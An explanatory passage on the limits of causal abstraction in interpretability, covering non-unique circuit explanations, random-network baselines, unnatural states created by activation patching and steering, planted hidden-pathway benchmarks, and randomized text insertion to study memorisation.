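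The inputs are random, but the treatment is not fixed in advance. Training searches for edits that make the network agree with the algorithm, among all those the family of maps allows. This is like the organiser of the training course deciding what the course consisted of after seeing which activities came before good scores. Researchers therefore measure the final accuracy on new pairs. This guards against a map that fits only the pairs it was trained on, but not against one that produces the agreement by computing part of the algorithm itself.

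### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even without a trained map, more than one algorithm can fit. The made-up network also fits this one perfectly:

M = x + y + z, N = x + y − z, output = (M² − N²)/4.

This is the quarter-square method, an old way of multiplying with a table of squares. Here M is h₁. Copying M from the source run to the base run gives 8.75 in both the algorithm and the network, and the two agree for every other pair as well. "Add, then multiply" and "take the difference of two squares" both score 1 on the same layer of the same network.

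In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. They followed both strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to look for a circuit and then interpret its parts. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for where it fits in the network.

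| What might have been unique | Test a candidate had to pass | Found in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Computes XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed | 85 circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Gives every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations | 536 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | Both of the two algorithms tried |
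| The place where an algorithm sits | Interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | 159 places for the two algorithms together |

In total, there are 45,702 explanations of a network with two inputs, six hidden neurons and one output. Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible with one another, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

The total somewhat overstates the disagreement. For another XOR network, the paper lists the interpretations of one circuit and all the algorithms that fit, and some of them differ only in wording. One algorithm has the variables "A or B" and "not both", and another has "neither" and "both". The second pair negates the first and occupies the same neurons, so many people would call this one algorithm with the labels reversed.

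Other differences concern situations that never arise. In the circuit whose interpretations the paper lists, one neuron receives signals from two others, which may stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Its activations fit an OR of these two statements and a copy of the first equally well. The two interpretations differ only if the first statement is false and the second is true. No input can produce that combination, because both inputs would have to be 1 while neither was. An edit could force it, but would put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself.

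Still, some of the ambiguity is between real locations in the network. In the same network, either of two first-layer neurons can hold the variable "A or B", with an accuracy of 1 in both cases. The problem does not shrink as networks grow. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations under the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and under the algorithm-first strategy from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one place for one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

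A preference for simplicity does not settle which explanation is correct either. In these experiments, more than one explanation tied for sparsest. The paper also raises the question of whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### When the map does the work

The XOR searches assigned variables to particular neurons. DAS allows many more ways of mapping variables to a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map is allowed, then under conditions they consider mild, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

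The made-up network shows how this can happen. Consider a third algorithm, which multiplies first and then adds:

P = x × z, Q = y × z, output = P + Q.

No map of any kind can align this algorithm with the two activations. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) both produce the state (7, −1), but Q is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. If the researcher copies P = 2 from the source input (2, 3, 1), the algorithm's output should be 10 in the first case and 6 in the second. The network is in the same state both times, so it can't produce both outputs, and causal abstraction correctly rules the algorithm out.

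Now give the middle layer a third activation, h₃ = x, which the later layers ignore. The network's behaviour is exactly the same. But a researcher can now use the map

P = h₃ × Z, Q = (S − h₃) × Z,

with Z as the third coordinate and S and Z computed from h₁ and h₂ as before. Copying P = 2 into the base run leaves Q = 8 and Z = 4. Translated back, the state has S = (2 + 8)/4 = 2.5, so h₁ = 6.5 and h₂ = −1.5, and the network outputs (42.25 − 2.25)/4 = 10. This is the right answer, and the map is right for every other pair too. The algorithm now scores 1, although the network never multiplies x by z. The multiplication takes place in the map.

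The general proof relies on the same trick. The map rewrites each activation vector as a code with two parts, the values of the algorithm's variables and a record of the input. A swap combines the variables from one input with the record of another, often giving a code that no input produces. The map can translate this new code into any activation vector it likes, so it picks one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues need five conditions:

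1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so that the code can include a record of it. The third activation restored this property in the example.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, and every layer has at least one to spare.
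5. The unedited network solves the task.

They show that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. For the indirect-object task, their algorithm had one variable, recording whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair. They aligned it with Pythia, a family of open language models whose training checkpoints are public. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and high accuracy on the two smallest trained models, which never learn it. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint,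 including the one before training began. The theorem does not cover models that cannot do the task, because it assumes that the network solves it.

In another task, the network received two pairs of vectors and had to determine whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers hold the relevant variables in a more accessible form. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared.

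The maps for language models did fail one check. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. This suggests that the maps had learned how to make the network produce particular names. Testing on new sentences with the same names had not revealed this problem.

### The restriction is an assumption

The obvious reply is to restrict the map. A linear map cannot align the multiply-first algorithm with the made-up network, with or without the third activation, because it can't multiply one activation by another. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training, roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem does not apply to linear maps, and they recommend them when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly.

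But the claim now rests on that assumption, so "this network implements the algorithm" becomes "this network implements the algorithm, if it stores the variables linearly". The data can't justify the assumption, just as they couldn't settle the choice between the two equations that fitted the same test scores. It needs an argument about how networks store information, and the interchange experiments can't provide one because researchers must choose a family of maps before running them.

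Other evidence on whether models represent concepts linearly is mixed. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, but researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. Some researchers define "linear" broadly enough to include features that occupy several dimensions, which changes which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards linearity but admit they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even with linear maps, part of the score may come from the map rather than the model.

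Researchers might instead take the restriction from the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using rules from phonology, morphology and syntax to decide which variables and structures to look for. These rules give an independent reason to prefer some algorithms and would exclude many arbitrary ones. The restriction is still an assumption, since a network trained on text may handle a language without following the linguists' rules.

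### Comparing with a random network

Neuroscientists demonstrated an extreme version of this problem in 2009 when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar results for AI models in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In their own demonstration, they replaced all the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summary measures of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

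A random network can pass such a test without having learned anything. It gives different words different vectors, so its average activation contains some information about which words a review uses, and the probe can learn the rest. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can also find apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. This is a reason not to treat a readable list of features as evidence that training put them there.

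The paper's remedy is to apply the whole method to many networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the trained network were another random draw, a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. This part of the argument is design-based because the researcher assigns the comparison networks' weights using a known rule.

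Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks for each test, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. A layer of the trained network had to beat all 20 to count as significant. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. In a test of whether a Pythia model represents the locations of places, they randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, which already contain some geographic information. The model's final layers still did better than the randomised ones. With only 20 comparisons, a non-significant result is weak evidence that training added nothing.

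The flexible maps that reached 100% on random Pythia models would fail this test, but the paper calls removing such false positives "a very low bar for interpretability". Passing the test shows only that the trained network differs from random ones in some way that the method detects. Both algorithms for the made-up network could pass easily, as could thousands of the XOR explanations.

Its larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a parameter of a statistical model, to be estimated with a stated uncertainty. A researcher would first specify three things: a distribution μ of causal questions about the network, a class of explanations that are allowed, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

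L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)], with question q drawn from μ.

An explanation is identified if every other explanation in the class has a larger error, not counting those that differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as relabelling. μ plays a similar role to the intervention distribution in Asiaee's framework, but here the researcher must also state which explanations are competing. If μ contains only swaps in the middle layer of the made-up network, "add, then multiply" and the quarter-square method both have an error of zero. Reporting only one of them would overstate the evidence. The proposal still relies on the assumption about maps, but makes it an explicit part of the class of allowed explanations.

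### What a good fit still establishes

Causal abstraction is still useful despite these limits. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives it a precise mathematical form, which allows for degrees of faithfulness and covers activation patching, steering, sparse autoencoders and DAS in one language. Once someone has fixed a map between a network and an algorithm, the claim that the two respond alike to a set of swaps is definite and can be false. The two-activation example, for instance, ruled out the multiply-first algorithm. A map that stays accurate on new names or new kinds of sentence also lets an engineer predict and control the network, even though other explanations may also fit.

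For some purposes, it is enough that an explanation fits the interventions, even if others fit them too. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation needs only to serve a stated purpose, such as prediction or control. Defenders of DAS have used this view to answer the charge that it can act through hidden pathways. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. In the made-up network, the right algorithm depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change the sum without touching z needs the first, whereas someone who wants to know what a fault in h₁ would do can read the answer directly off the second.

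This defence works less well when the explanation has to predict something beyond the tests. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network will behave well on inputs unlike any it has processed. Two algorithms that were equally useful on familiar inputs may predict different behaviour on the new ones, and their past usefulness doesn't indicate which prediction is right.

Some apparent disagreements also disappear when researchers test them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran a standard circuit-finding algorithm three times for each model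 and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit. Repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 39%, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the circuits were specialised. Connections found in just one condition improved performance on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. Swapping activations between a run with rare words and a run with common ones worked as well as swapping within a band, with an accuracy of at least 0.94 in those four models.

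A method that never finds differences would give the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. Separate experiments confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these. It could have missed small differences on the copying task, and it did not examine individual word positions or features within a component.

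This makes the large numbers of circuits in the XOR experiments somewhat less worrying, since many may be different samples of one mechanism. But a network might instead contain several redundant routes, each able to do the copying alone, and the search might pick a different one each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence also fits this possibility, and that testing it would require disabling several circuits together. Showing that circuits are interchangeable also does not reveal which algorithm they carry out.

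### Why more of the same tests cannot decide

The two surviving algorithms for the made-up network give the same output for every edit to its middle layer, including edits designed with only one of them in mind. Copying h₁ from the source run gives the state (6, −1). In the first algorithm's terms, S is 2.5 and Z is 3.5, so their product is 8.75. The quarter-square method gives the same result. The same translation works for any pair of numbers a researcher might put in the layer.

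Suppose a researcher draws an input X and an edit I at random and gives each algorithm a score, Y₁(X, I) or Y₂(X, I), for how well it predicts the network's output. If the two scores are equal for every input and edit that the researcher could draw, then

E[Y₁(X, I)] − E[Y₂(X, I)] = 0,

and the difference is also zero in every single run. A thousand runs give a confidence interval around a perfect score for both algorithms, and a million runs give a narrower one, again for both. Leamer's farmer was in the same position, since more plots could not reduce the uncertainty about the bias. Randomisation guarantees that the average is right for the edits in the test, and the rivals have the same average.

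To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a test on which they differ. The quarter-square method implies that something after the middle layer computes h₁², while "add, then multiply" doesn't specify how the model multiplies. If the researcher found an activation equal to h₁² and showed that editing it changes the output as the formula predicts, this would support the quarter-square method as the more detailed account. "Add, then multiply" would still be correct about the sums and products.

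New inputs can distinguish between other rival explanations, as the unfamiliar names did for the flexible maps, but each wider test has its own limits. A discussion under *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why. Given a network that fits an algorithm on a set of inputs, one can define another that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the algorithm on an input outside the set. Tests on the original inputs cannot distinguish the two networks, so any claim about other inputs needs an assumption that rules out the second network.

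## Edits that create states the model never reaches by itself

In the made-up network that computes (x + y) × z, copying h₁ from one run into another gave the middle layer the state (6, −1). No whole-number input produces this state, because it implies that x + y is 2.5. A researcher who uses such an edit to learn how the network handles ordinary inputs has to assume that the network works the same way in the new state. The lottery for the training course required no such assumption, because even without a lottery, some people attend courses and others don't.

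### Why unedited runs are not enough

Comparing treated with untreated people requires overlap, as in the reanalysis of LaLonde's data. In symbols, the condition is

0 < e(X) < 1,

where e(X) is the probability of treatment for someone with background characteristics X. If the organiser sends everyone under 30 on the course, e(X) is 1 for that group, and nobody can compare a 25-year-old who attended with one who stayed away. When e(X) is 0 or 1, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), it is hard even to say what the missing potential outcome means. Analysts often adjust for more characteristics to make unconfoundedness more plausible. As D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out, this also makes overlap harder to satisfy, since treatment becomes easier to predict.

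Inside a neural network, overlap fails completely. Suppose a researcher observes only unedited runs and wants to know whether an attention head causes refusals. Other activations also affect the answer, so the researcher needs runs in which the head's activation differs and everything else that feeds into the answer is the same. But the prompt fixes every activation, so given the prompt, the head has one activation with probability 1.

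Searching for a second prompt that changes the head's activation but leaves the layer below unchanged will almost surely fail. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different vectors at the last position. So if two runs agree on all the vectors in the layer below the head, they almost surely have the same prompt, and therefore the same head activation. The proof shows that random starting weights have zero probability of giving two prompts the same vector, and that ordinary training does not change this. Rounding the numbers can break the guarantee, but they found no identical vectors in billions of comparisons on six language models.

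The researcher could settle for runs that match approximately, or that match on only a few activations. Approximate matching assumes that the small remaining differences don't matter, and matching on a few activations assumes that the others don't matter. Both are assumptions about how the network computes, so the comparison would be model-based.

Methods that infer causes from patterns of independence also fail when some variables are determined by others. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, give an example in which X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean and Z is Y plus random noise. Y affects Z. But Y adds no information about Z for someone who knows X, because X determines Y, and X adds none for someone who knows Y. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no causal graph of the usual kind matches all the independences in this example. *Causal discovery for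 time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes what a standard algorithm does in such a case. It deletes the link between two variables whenever they are independent given a third, so it deletes both links to Z and leaves Z with no cause. Every neuron is a function of the layer below, so the problem also affects causal graphs of activations, as the forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* notes.

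Editing removes this obstacle because the researcher can set the head's activation to any value on any prompt without changing the other activations in its layer. But the resulting combination of activations may be one that no prompt produces.

### Where mixed states land

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with simple geometry how easily this happens. Suppose that the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius r. A researcher takes the first activation from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. The mixed state is (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

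√(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r,

which is outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In a box, the possible values of one activation don't depend on the other, which is what overlap would require.

Grant and colleagues also measured the states that three common methods produce: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. In each case, the edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

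Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost surely matches no state that a prompt produces. One can list all possible prompts, so the natural states are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector almost always lands between them. Even if a vector hit another prompt's state exactly, the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next token. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that some prompt could do the same. But their criterion is strict, since a state that misses a natural one by a billionth counts as unnatural, and the theorem does not show that the model computes differently in such a state.

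Larger swaps don't solve the problem. If a researcher replaces all the vectors in a layer with those from another prompt of the same length, the state is natural, but the rest of the run repeats the run on that prompt. Using nearly identical prompts keeps the mixed states closer to natural ones, but it can hide whatever the two prompts share, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found with swapped names.

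A randomised experiment still gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect of the edits it samples. But its external validity is in doubt, because the researcher wants to apply the result to unedited runs, which are not in the sampled population.

### Harmless and pernicious edits

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if the later computation ignores it. Suppose the next step multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

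W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

and everything after that step is unchanged. The third activation in the made-up network, which the later layers ignored, is a simple case.

A pernicious departure activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. In Grant and colleagues' example, four activations feed three units, and the network outputs "A" if the units' total is above zero. Each of the two classes, A and B, has two natural states. The edit adds the usual mean-difference steering vector, pointing from B to A.

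| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A". The first works entirely through unit 3, which is never active for a natural state of either class. One suggested safeguard is to move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. This brings the first edit's total back to 0 and reveals the hidden pathway through unit 3. But it also brings the second edit's total to 0, even though that edit used only unit 1, which is active in ordinary runs.

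A hidden pathway can also have effects that the researcher's tests miss. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that depends on the context. After the first edit, the network outputs "C" when this number exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the number must exceed 1.25. Tests only in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

Whether a departure from the model's normal states does harm depends on the claim. If the claim is only that adding the vector makes the network answer "A", it doesn't matter how the vector produces that answer. But the first edit is misleading if the claim is that the vector reproduces how the network normally recognises A.

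### A dispute over a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already built an edit that succeeds through a hidden pathway. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three activations (h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x) and returns 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is zero in every unedited run, so only h₃ carries x to the output in those runs.

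One can copy h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1. One can also copy the direction (1, 1, 0) by changing h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts until their sum equals its value in the source run.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, unedited | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, unedited | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, h₃ copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, direction (1, 1, 0) copied | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

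The two edits have the same effect. However, the second takes its information about the source from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and changes the output through h₂, which normally carries no information about the source. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Both edits create states that never occur in an unedited run, where h₁ and h₃ are always equal. The edit to h₃ produces a state √8 (about 2.83) from the nearest point on the line of natural states, and the edit through the dormant activation produces one √6 (about 2.45) away. Someone who trusted the edit that stayed closer to natural states would therefore choose the wrong one.

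Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that records which name comes first. They applied DAS to the neurons of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

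| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part is the part that doesn't affect the next step, which Makelov and colleagues took to be the name movers for the residual stream. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on this part, as in the small example. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in most feed-forward layers between two communicating components. They found one with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend using DAS on the residual stream and checking its results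 in other ways.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, raised several objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. One is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction fail the check. In the small network, the h₃ direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the second part, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the original effect. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the second part to length 1, but this figure comes from leaving it unscaled. Wu and colleagues thought rescaling would make the direction look even worse, but the patch then gives the full 5. It also gives 5 for the direction (1, 1, 0), because the output depends on only one combination of the activations. The check therefore passes both directions with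 rescaling and casts doubt on both without it.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any structure rather than an illusion of finding it. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters when several components contribute to a behaviour. Their second experiment changed facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the source's answer.

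They also reject the word "illusion". The small network's output can be rewritten as

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃,

which in an unedited run is x − x + x. On this reading, the edit along (1, 1, 0) changes the first term and leaves the other two alone, so it reveals a real fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that such cancelling terms are possible but doubt that so many layers contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

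Unedited runs cannot settle which reading is better, because the terms that cancel are always equal in those runs. Both sides can agree that the edit controls the output and that h₂ stays at zero without it. The edit is good evidence that the direction can control the network, but not that the network normally uses h₂ to pass on x.

### Planting a known answer

In a real model, nobody knows which successful edits use hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added such pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B with about 7 billion. Each planted unit computes

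a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later feed-forward layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value that u·x reaches on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore inactive on all these prompts, and the model's decisions stay the same. An edit that pushes u·x above b activates the unit, which then affects the answer.

In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". Each edit was meant to switch the answer. Liu and Chen then repeated the run with the planted pathways turned off. If a successful edit no longer worked, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They tested 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations.

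Liu and Chen planted the pathways in four ways. The first used new units, the second drove a single existing neuron, and the third drove 64 existing neurons. In these three versions, at least one unit leaves its natural range, so they call them unit-visible. In the fourth version, 128 neurons each stay within their natural range and only the combination is unusual.

Two measures of how far an edited state is from natural ones did poorly at detecting wrong mechanisms in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each measure by the probability that it rates a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state and a related measure based on nearby states scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were, as in the network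 with the dormant activation. Liu and Chen suggest that small edits are enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit. On the verb task, neither measure scored above 0.62.

Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the activations usually vary together, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across tasks and models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a patch that works through the genuine mechanism should also have a large effect, so effect size can't distinguish it from a pernicious one.

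The results were worst for edits found by training. Liu and Chen trained DAS with the planted pathways present and tested it on separate pairs of prompts. The next table shows the share of DAS successes in which those pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer. The ranges cover the three unit-visible versions.

| Model | Pronouns, unit-visible | Pronouns, in range | Verbs, unit-visible | Verbs, in range |
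|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0.2–7% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

DAS training rewards any edit that produces the right answer, regardless of how it does so. Testing on new prompts didn't reveal the problem, because the planted pathways worked on those prompts too. The percentages depend partly on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways, so they measure what DAS does when a shortcut is available and don't measure how often real models have one.

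They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 main directions of variation or the direction DAS had found in the original model. This excluded most of the genuine signal, so the restricted version should rarely succeed. On the pronoun task with unit-visible pathways, it still succeeded 8% to 26% of the time, and 76% to 100% of those successes relied mainly on planted pathways.

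In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS. On the pronoun task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still relied on the pathways.

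### Looking downstream

Liu and Chen's own detector checks what happens after the edit. It first records the range of each later neuron in unedited runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with every later neuron held within its range, and computes

HPC = (preference for the answer before holding − preference after) / typical preference in unedited runs,

counting negative results as zero. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. A harmless edit that the later layers ignore scores zero, however far it is from natural states.

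With unit-visible pathways, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on the same scale as the distance measures. These scores were almost guaranteed for the newly added units. Their natural range is zero, so holding them within it turns them off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong mechanism.

In-range pathways are the harder test, and HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. A version that first moves later activations towards nearby natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and 0.85 on verbs in Qwen, but it scored only 0.57 on pronouns in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. The detector also ignores attention and all positions except the last, and self-repair can distort its estimates.

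Like LaLonde's trial, the planted pathways provide a known answer for judging other methods. LaLonde found that a comparison group could match the trainees' earlier earnings and still give a badly wrong estimate. Similarly, an edited state can be close to natural ones and still work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen's answer is more exact than LaLonde's because they can repeat each run with the pathways off, whereas his benchmark was an uncertain estimate. But LaLonde's trial measured the effect of a real programme, while Liu and Chen built the mechanism they were looking for, so their benchmark can show whether a detector finds certain pathways but not whether ordinary models contain them.

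They therefore also applied HPC to the original models and counted the successful edits that scored above 1, meaning that unusual downstream activity contributes more than the model's typical preference for an answer. With ordinary patching, steering and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits scored above 1 in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none did in Qwen. Restricted DAS, excluding the original DAS direction and only one main direction of variation, had 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B. None scored above 1, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

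In Qwen, by contrast, about 30% of restricted DAS's successes on the verb task scored above 1 when one or four main directions were excluded (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). All of these involved edits at the last position. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway to turn off, they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism. Holding neurons within their ranges may also have disrupted the genuine computation.

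The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that HPC can detect. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. It detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways.

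## Variation assigned during training

Changing a model's training avoids the unnatural states that edits can create, because a model trained on different text reaches its states by itself. But developers usually train a large model only once, and a single finished model doesn't show how it would have turned out with other training.

Researchers can study individual texts instead of whole training runs. One run covers millions of texts, and each text can have its own treatment, such as the number of copies in the training data. The outcome is how well the finished model predicts that text. Such a study can be a randomised experiment, although it randomises the training data and not anything inside the model.

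### A lottery over texts

Whether a model memorises a text matters for privacy and copyright, and it probably depends on how often the text appears in the training data. Counting copies in ordinary data is a poor way to test this, because a sentence that people often repeat may also be simple enough for the model to predict without memorising it.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how misleading counts of a pattern in training data can be. They used artificial languages, each defined by a small random generator of strings. In one version, they generated training data in the ordinary way and related the number of times a pattern occurred to how well a model learned it. In the other, they set that number themselves while keeping the same mix of generators. The two versions gave different answers, and in one set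 of experiments the trend reversed. Generators that rarely produce a pattern tend to differ from the others in ways that also affect learning.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts into the ordinary web text used to train their models. They randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer options for small collections). They also removed 7,540 documents that matched any of these texts, so that texts assigned zero copies would be absent from the training data. The insertions made up 0.08% of a training set of 100 billion tokens. Because they drew the number of copies separately for each text, a single training run is enough for a randomized experiment.

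The table shows how well a simple test tells inserted texts from texts with zero copies, using only how well the largest model predicts each text. The score is the probability that the test ranks an inserted text above one with zero copies, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Copies in training | Passages from rarely downloaded books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
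| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

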